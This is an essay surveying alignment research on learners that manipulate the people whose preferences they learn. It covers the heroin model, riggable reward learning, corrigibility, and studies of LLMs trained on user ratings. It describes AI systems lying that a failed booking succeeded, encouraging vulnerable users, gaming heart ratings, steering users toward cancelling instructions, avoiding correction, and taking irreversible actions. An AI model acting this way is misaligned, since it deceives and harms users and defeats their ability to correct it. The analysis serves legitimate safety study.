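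The MIRI discussions also produced a more alarming case. A machine can build a house openly, with an 80 percent chance that it is flawless, or manipulatively, hiding any flaws so well that nobody finds them. The human then approves the house or has it torn down. Any house she tears down is worth 0, and an openly built house she approves is worth 10. The machine doesn't know how she feels about manipulation. A manipulatively built house she approves is worth −100 if she minds manipulation and 11 if she thinks it is wonderful.

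CIRL assumes that the human plays her best strategy. Under that assumption, she would tear down a manipulative house if she minded manipulation, so her approval proves that she likes being manipulated. In fact she approves because she can't see the flaws. Building openly is worth 8 on average if she tears down the flawed houses. If the odds are even that she minds manipulation, a machine that predicts she will play her best strategy values the manipulative house at only 5.5 and builds openly. A machine that correctly predicts her approval, but still interprets it by the CIRL assumption, values the manipulative house at 11, so its better prediction leads it to manipulate her.

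### The heroin model

Armstrong's online essay *Heroin model* formalizes this. As in the story of the feast, the machine chooses whether to inject a person with heroin or leave him alone, but this model also shows what happens as the machine learns. There are five possible responses, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The person desperately seeks more after an injection and moderately avoids it otherwise.

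The machine assumes that the person is rational and that his preferences are a fixed fact it can't influence. At first it knows little about how he reacts. It gives a probability of 0.45 to his strongly disliking heroin and 0.45 to his mildly disliking it. The remaining 0.1 covers everything else, including 20 compound preferences such as "strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on him, mildly dislikes it if not". A strong preference counts as 2 and a mild one as 1, so even if the remaining 0.1 all favoured heroin strongly, the injection would be worth only

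$$0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

Leaving him alone is worth at least 1.15. The machine withholds the heroin, as it should.

The machine then learns exactly how he reacts in both cases. Only the compound preference just described makes both reactions rational. Under that preference, an injection is worth 2 and leaving him alone is worth 1, so the machine injects him.

A machine with the right theory would assume that the drug hijacks his planner, so it would not treat his desperate behaviour after an injection as evidence of his preferences. It would still count his moderate avoidance when left alone. With the same starting probabilities, that avoidance would make a mild dislike at least 82 percent likely, and the injection would be worth −0.45 at most. But because planner-reward pairs are ambiguous, the machine can't learn which theory is right, and in this example more data about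 the person makes a harmless machine dangerous.

### Taylor, Christiano and Armstrong

Christiano and another alignment researcher, Jessica Taylor, challenged Armstrong in the comments on his essays. They accepted that human irrationality is hard to model, but doubted that a properly built learner would have any reason to steer people.

Christiano's argument starts from the premise that a person's preferences exist before the machine acts. A Bayesian learner then can't expect its own actions to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 percent sure that the person prefers "home", and one answer to its question would raise this to 90 percent while the other would lower it to 15. The first answer must then have a probability of 60 percent, since $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$. If the robot knows it has made the person certain to answer "home", hearing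 that answer doesn't change its belief.

Christiano extended this to a learner with a false model of people. Suppose it could easily make someone say he likes death, and it believes that anyone who says so really does. If it recognises that its action would cause the statement, it won't treat the statement as evidence. If it doesn't recognise this, it has no reason to take the action. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent between these two cases. He allowed two exceptions, though he didn't think anyone would do either. A designer might specify directly how observations change the learned reward function, without modelling how preferences cause what people say. Or the designer's model might treat the preferences as affected by the machine's actions.

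Taylor tested the idea on a numerical example. A person has a 40 percent chance of liking heroin. An injection is worth 5 to him if he likes it and −5 if he doesn't, and going without is worth 0. After the machine acts, he reports his preference correctly 80 percent of the time. An injection has an expected value of $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 5 = -1$ and yields no extra information, so the machine doesn't give it. The machine wrongly expects that an injected person would probably say he dislikes heroin, but this mistake is harmless because it gives the machine no reason to inject him.

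She suspected that Armstrong's machine used two models, one to predict what the person will say and another to interpret it. With her numbers, such a machine could predict that an injected man will say he likes heroin, but still treat the statement as 80 percent reliable. Its probability that he likes heroin would rise to $0.32/0.44$, or about 73 percent, and the injection would be worth about 2.3 instead of −1. The machine in the house example made this error. Taylor objected that nobody had proposed such a learner, and Christiano agreed that using two models was odd.

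Armstrong replied that his argument didn't depend on the error. His machine consistently believes that people are always rational, and it predicts their behavior correctly by assigning them compound preferences. Suppose someone points a gun at a man and tells him to report that he is blissfully happy. A sensible model would infer that he is lying, while the rational model would infer that he enjoys being threatened in this way. The machine isn't trying to change its beliefs about the man, so it injects him without violating Christiano's argument.

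In the comments in another copy of *Heroin model*, Taylor then questioned the comparison between the two branches. She pointed out that "this reward if injected, that reward if not" predicts the same behaviour as "this reward minus 1,000 if injected, that reward if not". As with the unknown scale in the story of the feast, the constant can't be inferred from anything the person does. The machine might learn either version, depending on its prior, so its behaviour is undefined. In Armstrong's own example, subtracting 2 from the injected branch changes the comparison from 2 against 1 to 0 against 1, and the machine does not inject him. The weight $\mu$ in Armstrong's proposal for preference divergence points also supplies the missing comparison, but in a different way.

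One reader illustrates her point with a hypothetical drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Anyone who has taken it will seek it desperately and rationally, yet will have gained nothing by starting. Their desperation shows how much better it is for an addict to have the drug than to lack it, but not that being addicted is better than never having started.

Armstrong had treated strong heroin-seeking as evidence that the branch where the person is injected gives a high reward. Taylor asked why it wasn't equally good evidence of a very low reward for going without, and he conceded the point. She also objected to his claim that the machine makes people easier to satisfy, since an addict might demand twice as much heroin as it can supply. Armstrong answered that the addiction was only a first step, after which the machine could offer heroin to anyone who confirms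 that his true reward function is whatever the machine finds easiest to maximise. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a flaw, probably because of the same missing constants.

She also suggested a way to find the constant. If the injection always accompanies an event that the person can influence, a rational person will try to cause or prevent the event, and so reveal which branch he prefers. If he does neither, the machine should treat the branches as equal and has no reason to favour one. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a later restatement of Armstrong's position, accepts that suitable constants could remove the pressure towards one branch. But the machine would first have to recognise that a reward function is a compound of two others. It can't do that from the mathematics alone, because one can also describe the compounds as basic and the basic reward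 functions as compounds of them.

The same essay mentions that a person could use her first action to express a preference between the branches, if she knew that the machine might manipulate her and had some way of telling it her preference. The smoker did almost exactly this when she said, "Never bring me cigarettes, even if I ask." She was trying to influence which branch she ends up on, so a learner using Taylor's method should conclude that she values the other branch less, assuming that she was thinking clearly on Monday.

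Christiano's argument refutes the claim that any learner will try to bias its own evidence. A learner that correctly treats preferences as fixed facts has no such motive, even if its model of people is otherwise poor. Taylor shows that the heroin model doesn't predict an injection, because the result depends on constants that Armstrong chose. But her argument doesn't show that the learner would hold back either. Designers set these constants through the learner's starting beliefs, even if they never think about them. Armstrong is therefore right that a learner with no motive to steer people can still act as a manipulator would, if its model of rationality is false and the constants happen to produce that behavior.

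### What language models learned from simulated users

Christiano doubted that anyone would directly specify how a person's response determines the reward, but training a language model on its users' ratings comes close to this. A thumbs-up makes the model more likely to produce the rated output, and the method includes no check on whether that output caused the user to want what they then approved of.

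Sycophancy and steering are easy to confuse. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) summarises the usual definition of a sycophantic model as one that adapts its output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect. An assistant is sycophantic if it tells the smoker she deserves a cigarette after she has asked for one. Steering goes further, because the output changes what the user later says or does, which raises the reward. The assistant steers her if it brings up her hard day at half past ten so that she cancels her instruction by eleven.

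Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced both effects. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

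| Situation | What the model learned to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage him | Pleasing |
| A user asks a political question that reveals his views | Agree, however extreme the views | Pleasing |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it worked, or talk him out of the trip | Deception and steering |
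| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that he is more likely to do it | Steering |

The would-be traveller is the clearest parallel to the window. The model can't book his flight, so it asks whether he really wants to go to New York in this weather. If he loses interest, the failed booking no longer disappoints him. The would-be smoker's case depends more on the researchers' set-up, which they call unrealistic. They programmed users who took the harmful step to have a good experience, which could lead them to give higher ratings later.

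In the conversations about harmful wishes, Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, even when the descriptions did not say they were gullible. The smoker's assistant wouldn't need such clues, since it would know her history and when her resolve usually fails.

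Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training examples, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking task, this filter stopped the lying, but the model began discouraging the trip instead, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

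When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but it suggests that asking an assistant to explain itself would be a weak safeguard, since the smoker's assistant might report sincerely, if a model can be sincere, that the cigarette was for her own good.

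This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce steering when the ratings reward it, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it. The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all these models are now old and small. The conversations lasted one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so the study doesn't show a model gradually overcoming someone's resistance over a week. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. The annotators gave wrong ratings because they had false beliefs, and the study didn't examine whether what they wanted changed.

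### Hearts, thumbs and pleasing answers

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this signal combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

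Internal tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

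This shows a bias towards pleasing answers, and perhaps nothing more. OpenAI didn't report that the model had learned to change what users would later ask for or approve of. It also changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. Still, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If 2 percent of them were as easy to exploit as the vulnerable users in the simulation, that would be 10 million people.

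Sycophancy can arise even when a model doesn't predict how to change the user, because people reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. It also describes the mathematical result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). To a first approximation, training pushes a model towards agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average learned reward than the others, and away from it if their average is lower.

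A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of its drafts, the drafts are otherwise equally good, and the reward model adds a tiny bonus for agreement. If training keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts, it will keep an agreeing draft 15 times in 16, because all four disagree only 1 time in 16.

Training a model for tone can also make it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimated the effect at 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Like the studies of preference data, this study concerns how a model responds to views the user already holds.

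In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would tap a heart on a reply from the company's chatbot. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand, but across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts correlated at 0.95. The researchers then trained a chatbot on this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7 percent and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. The tone became more positive and "bubbly", and helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat.

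Most of this is pleasing users rather than steering them, with one possible exception. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and under strong training the chatbot began to close its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" If such a line prompts users to say goodbye too and tap the heart, the chatbot is steering them, in a small way, toward the response it is rewarded for. But Han and colleagues describe the lines as gaming the reward and don't establish that they changed what users did, so their main effect may have been to raise the reward model's scores.

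Their result on refusals matters more for the smoker. The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty. An assistant that follows the smoker's standing instruction has to refuse her on the nights when she asks for a cigarette, which is when she is least likely to tap the heart. Training on her reactions would teach it to give in, and a system that could also predict what made her ask would have an incentive to prompt her to ask.

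## Protecting the override from the learner's influence

The smoker's assistant has an incentive to prompt her to cancel her instruction, because it scores higher when she does. Its designer would do better to remove the assistant's incentive to influence her choice than to take away her power to cancel, because she would need that power if the instruction turned out to be a mistake.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

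A learner can influence what it learns only if it is still learning while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies such learners. Its running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and adopts the answer as her reward function. Becoming a banker is easier, so she gets 10 if she ends up with the banker's reward function and only 1 if she ends up with the doctor's. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so she asks her mother.

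Formally, a learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after every possible history $h$, where a history lists everything the learner did and observed. The learner's policy $\pi$ affects which histories are likely. A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, both at the outset and from any later point. The learner may still expect to find something out, but it can't expect its own actions to push the result in a particular direction. If they can, the process is riggable, as it is for the child.

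An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard. Let $\mu$ stand for the environment, meaning the facts outside the learner's control. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule links environments to reward functions so that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in. The same would be true for the child if her parents always agreed, because asking either parent would tell her what both thought.

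Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose each of the child's parents is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chances are even whichever parent she asks, so she can't shift the average. But if her parents happen to disagree, her reward function depends on which of them she asked, and no fact outside her control settles it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This counterpart can be peculiar. If both of the child's parents favour banking, for example, the "true" reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The theorem guarantees that the learner has some fact to discover, but people might not recognise that fact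 as what the person wants.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded if white wins, so the process is unriggable. But the program makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

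The smoker's assistant could do something similar. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to keep or cancel her instruction tonight, and it can persuade her at noon to let a coin flip decide. The chances stay even, so the assistant hasn't rigged the result, but the result no longer depends on what she wants. The assistant would have a reason to suggest the coin flip if knowing the answer by noon saved it an evening trip to the shop.

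*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a condition that would rule out both the swap and the coin. The learner's actions must not change the expected probability of any reward function, whatever other fact is taken as given. The swap violates this condition because, given that the chess coin lands heads, it changes the probability that the program's goal is for white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build a learner that meets the condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

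### What a riggable learner gives up

A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse by every reward function it could end up with. Suppose that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up wanting. By the banker's reward function, asking her is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. By the doctor's, the values are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both reward functions, but the child still asks her mother, because she compares 9 as a banker with 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice if it maximises its expected reward. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if its reward functions were swapped in some way.

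The smoker's assistant could behave like the child. In the earlier calculation, the remark about her hard day raised the average value of an evening from 5 to 7.5. If the remark also upset her, and this took away 1 point whether or not she cancelled, the average would still be 6.5, so the assistant would make the remark.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as a robot on a small grid. The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching some money if it is a banker, or 1 for reaching a stethoscope if it is a doctor, minus 0.1 for every move. The father is one square away and the mother two. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and until then it gives the two careers equal weight. A counterfactual learner adopts the answer the mother would give if asked, which the researchers take as the correct reward function.

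| What the robot knows about the answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
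| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the robot knows that its mother will say "banker", it still goes to ask her, because only an answer it has received changes its reward function. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids asking, so that its reward function keeps giving half credit for the money. Both processes are riggable. If the parents' answers are independent, the process is unriggable, but the robot asks its father because he is nearer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. The process is uninfluenceable only when the parents always agree.

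Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect an override, because overriding a learner often modifies what it learns. To build an uninfluenceable learner, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including details such as what counts as asking a parent.

### Learning from the past, or from a world without the assistant

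A learner can't change what has already happened, so if it has to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that function is. If the reward function is instead the one that someone will write in an hour's time, the learner can write that function itself.

The smoker's assistant could work from the first kind of envelope by learning only from what she said and did before it started work. The assistant would then gain nothing from its remark at half past ten, but it would also ignore anything she said later, including her instruction if she gave it a day after the assistant started. An instruction she gave before it started would be permanent, so the assistant would refuse the dying woman on the balcony as firmly as the woman in withdrawal.

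Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third envelope, containing what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still write a message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A designer picks a default policy, such as doing nothing, and the learner adopts whatever the original process would have taught it under that policy. On the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother.

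On the fourth night, the assistant would estimate what the smoker would have said at eleven if it had kept quiet. Its remark can't change that answer. Unlike a fixed record, the estimate can also reflect later changes in her life. She would have fallen ill with or without an assistant, so the estimate can take account of her wish to smoke on the balcony.

However, nobody can observe what she would have said. The assistant has to predict it, and no later event will reveal a wrong prediction. If the default is a house without an assistant, the comparison also becomes less relevant over time. Without the assistant's help, she might have gone back to smoking within a week, and what she would have wanted two years after that is a poor guide to what she actually wants. Her actual words also no longer have a direct effect. If she says "stop", the assistant treats this only as evidence of what she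 would have said in the default case, and it may conclude that she would have said nothing.

### Compensating the learner

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong proposes directly removing the learner's motive to influence the override by compensating it for any change in its reward function. The idea began with off switches. Some people had suggested making a machine falsely believe that nobody would ever press the switch. Armstrong preferred to leave its beliefs accurate and adjust its values to make it indifferent to being switched off.

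Suppose an agent is maximising a reward function $u$ and receives a signal to change to $v$. At that moment, its reward function becomes

$$v - E(v \mid \text{changes to } v) + E(u \mid \text{stays with } u)$$

plus a constant from any earlier changes. The middle term removes what it expects to gain under $v$, and the last term adds what it would have expected if it had kept $u$. To make "stays with $u$" a real possibility, the signal passes through a device that has a minute chance of blocking it for good.

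In the smoker's house, $u$ is the reward function while her instruction is in force, and it makes the evening worth 4. If she cancels the instruction, $v$ makes a cigarette worth 9. The adjusted reward for fetching it is $9 - 9 + 4 = 4$, so the evening is worth 4 whether she cancels or not, and the assistant gains nothing from the remark. The assistant still obeys her when she cancels, because if going without is now worth 0, failing to bring the cigarette would leave it with $0 - 9 + 4 = -5$.

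Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues $u$ until the change and $v$ after it, and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change. But an agent that doesn't care whether the signal arrives has no reason to keep the channel working. It might take the switch apart if it needed the materials, or build helper programs that can't receive the signal.

The assistant will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose it is almost sure that the smoker will cancel tonight, and throwing away the only packet in the house this afternoon would gain a hundredth of a point under $u$. It will throw the packet away, even though by evening it will want her to have it, because the compensation cancels that loss in advance. Similarly, if a sympathetic remark at half past ten would make her feel slightly better by the standards of $u$, the assistant will make it regardless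 of whether she then gives in. It may therefore still steer her by accident, even though compensation removes its motive for doing so.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

A learner can instead judge all its plans by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. If the assistant scores this evening's possible outcomes under her current instruction, it can't raise its score by getting her to cancel that instruction, because a cigarette would still get the same score.

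The result depends on whether the learner accounts for its own future changes. If it does, it predicts that a new reward function would make it act in ways that are bad by its current standards, so it tries to keep the reward function it has. Christiano's delivery robot avoided the restaurant for this reason. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an expert gives correct feedback about what to collect, and a fool approves of everything. If both chase the learner to give it feedback, it runs from both, but once the fool has caught it, it runs only from the expert.

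If a learner ignores future changes to its reward function, it plans as if it would always follow the current one, so it has no reason to seek or avoid feedback. Armstrong's compensated agent behaves similarly, because it also plans as if the signal to change will never get through. Everitt and Hutter think ignoring future changes is clearly the better design for a learner that takes feedback, though training could accidentally produce a learner that takes them into account. They suggest this may happen with methods that learn from the actions a system actually takes, but may not with methods that learn the value of the best available action.

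An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function may also take actions that later corrections can't undo. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to correct it, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function rewards every diamond. Likewise, the smoker's assistant might sign her up to a scheme that bars her for life from every tobacconist in town. If she decided, after months of thought, to smoke again, the assistant would accept her decision at once, but neither of them could undo the ban.

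Everitt and Hutter distinguish two degrees of corrigibility. A weakly corrigible system has no incentive to prevent correction. A strongly corrigible system also keeps the user's means of correction working and avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. A learner that ignores its future changes is only weakly corrigible. Its reward function could penalise irreversible acts, but the penalty would have to be accurate before the learner found such an act worth doing.

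### Christiano's two fixes

Christiano's essay on Arbital offers two ways to stop the delivery robot from avoiding its user. One is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about process. If asked whether the robot should avoid him so that he can't correct it, the user would obviously say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where he wants his parcels. The smoker would also say no if asked whether the assistant should mention her hard day to make her give in.

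Christiano notes that what the robot learns this way is more like a robust instruction than a human value, because people have no basic interest in how a robot reaches its decisions. He finds this approach less principled but easy to adapt to systems with limited memory and approximate reasoning, and it made him much more optimistic about controlling AI. For the smoker, what the assistant learns may be closer to a real value, since she might object to being manipulated even if the evening turned out well. But the assistant has to generalise from the objections it has learned, and she may never have thought to object to its turning on the balcony light at half past ten.

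The other fix is to give the robot a fixed definition of its goal and treat what the user wants as a fact to discover. The robot then evaluates a plan by what it expects to believe after all its interactions with the user, including future ones. If the definition covered only past interactions, the robot would go back to avoiding the restaurant.

Everitt and Hutter consider this design's incentives excellent because the learner's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. Under this design, the smoker's assistant does better by not mentioning her hard day, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed reward.

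To work this out, the robot needs to know how her answers depend on both what she wants and what it has just said to her. Everitt and Hutter point out that the robot can't learn this dependence from data, because it never observes her true reward function. A designer has to specify the dependence instead. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in inferring preferences from behaviour, and it is worst for influences that nobody anticipated. Christiano accepts that the fixed definition becomes philosophically subtle when the robot can't do the full calculation.

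A person may also have no view yet for the learner to discover. On Monday, the smoker has a settled view about Friday's craving, but perhaps none about how she would want to spend her last months if she were dying. She will have to form one, and may do so partly by talking to her assistant.

### When people really change their minds

A record of what someone wanted before the system arrived can be as wrong as a manipulated record. Carroll and colleagues, who told the story of Alice and her diet, drop the assumption that a person has a single reward function. In their model, a person's cognitive state $\theta$ includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

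Their simplest example is Bob, whose recommender system can expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In his natural state, Bob wants never to see this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants always to see it, even if he recovers.

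Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The smoker's case has the same problem. An assistant that arrived on Monday would hold her to her resolution to quit, but one that arrived a month earlier, when she was happy to smoke, would have worked against it.

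Initial preferences can even lead a system to make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant pushes him to become one, he will hate the life, but according to his initial reward function, the assistant should keep pushing him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts, and find flaws in all of them.

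| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have been at each moment without the system | Can't improve on her natural course |
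| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her reward function develops as it would have without the system | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence works at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A reward function that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

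Several of the remedies for rigging reappear here. Learning only from the past is close to initial reward, and asking what she would have said without the assistant is close to natural shifts. Shortening the system's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy either. An assistant that planned only a minute ahead would have no reason to spend half an hour softening her up, but also no reason to help her through a craving that will pass by midnight. A short horizon can also make things worse, because clickbait pleases a user for a moment and loses her trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon would account for that loss.

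Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is unambiguously good. Under it, the assistant could make the smoker tea on the fourth night and sit up with her, which both the version of her that wants to quit and the version that wants a cigarette might prefer to being left alone. It couldn't fetch her a cigarette, because the version that wants to quit would object. But the rule would also stop it from fetching one for the dying woman, as long as some possible version of her would still object.

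They suspect that no definition of the best policy will work when preferences can change. They also note that one can retell an example such as Bob's so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics. Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love the later ones. So the mathematics can't always determine whether a change is good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concluded that even when a model includes preference changes, designers still have to decide which ones count as improvements.

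This doesn't make every choice equally good. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The reward functions in their model can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, so the smoker can't use them to express that she would accept being argued out of her resolution but not being worn down. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences to capture which kinds of influence are legitimate.

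### Persuasion or manipulation

The smoker might ask her assistant what doctors know about cutting down gradually, read the studies it finds, and sincerely revise her instruction. The assistant has influenced her, but few people would call this manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes significant drawbacks to treating every significant change of preference as manipulation. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), users want some changes in their preferences, whether or not the system caused them. A system that respects users' autonomy would therefore have to know which changes they want.

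To protect the override channel, the assistant has to know which influences on it are manipulative. That depends on which influences the smoker would accept, which is one of her meta-preferences. But the assistant learns her meta-preferences from what she says and does, through the same channel it is supposed to protect. Suppose she objects at noon to the assistant talking about cigarettes in the evening, but finds the talk comforting at 10:45 p.m. An assistant that gains from such talk will ask her at 10:45 p.m. whether she accepts it. After a few months of such talk, she may accept it at noon too.

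If an assistant changes both what a smoker wants and what she thinks of being influenced, checking whether her preferences agree with her meta-preferences won't reveal the change, because the two would still agree. Both versions of Bob are also consistent, and each approves of the policy that suits him.

One option is to rely on the views about influence that she held before the assistant arrived. The assistant didn't shape those views, but relying on them freezes her meta-preferences, just as a fixed record of what she wants would freeze her preferences. She may reasonably change her mind about what sort of persuasion she welcomes, as people do when they start therapy or leave a religion.

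Another option is for the assistant to default to less influence when it can't tell whether an influence is legitimate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, define a set of "safe shifts", such as the ways users' preferences would have changed without the system, and penalise a recommender for moving them outside it. They estimate these shifts with a model trained on past interactions, and the method worked well in simulations. But *Constructive Alignment* warns that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. The smoker may well relapse if left alone. If relapse counts as her natural course, an assistant that helped her quit would be moving her outside the safe set.

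Designers can also break the circle with a few fixed rules that the assistant doesn't learn from her and can't talk her out of. The rules might forbid it to bring up cancelling the instruction, or to choose when she confirms a cancellation or which friend acts as her witness. Such rules stop the remark at half past ten without any general theory of manipulation, but they are crude. An assistant that may not mention cancelling can still leave the balcony door open and an ashtray on the table. It may also have to keep quiet about a new medical finding that she would want to know about.

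Choosing the rules requires a value judgement, and so would asking users instead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers having Facebook ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. It calls this promising, but adds that some users' meta-preferences conflict directly with platforms' interests, and that following certain meta-preferences might be unethical. The woman's request never to be given food is an example of a meta-preference that might be unethical to follow.

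Several independent channels would make it harder for the assistant to get the answer it wants. Suppose that three sources can report whether the smoker has changed her mind: her answer at breakfast, her diary and a friend who sees her every week. Each reports a change nine times in ten when she has really changed her mind, and five times in ten when the assistant has only been trying to persuade her in the evenings. A single report favours a real change by 1.8 to 1. If all three agree, and their errors are independent, the ratio is $0.9^3/0.5^3$, or about 5.8 to 1. If the assistant also helps her write the diary and chats with the friend, the errors are no longer independent, and three reports may be little better evidence than one.

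The channels could include other machines. Everitt and Hutter describe recursive reward modelling, in which previously trained agents help the user judge a new one. Their help makes her a better judge and makes it harder for the new agent to take control from her. The helpers would have to be free of the new agent's influence and not share its faults.

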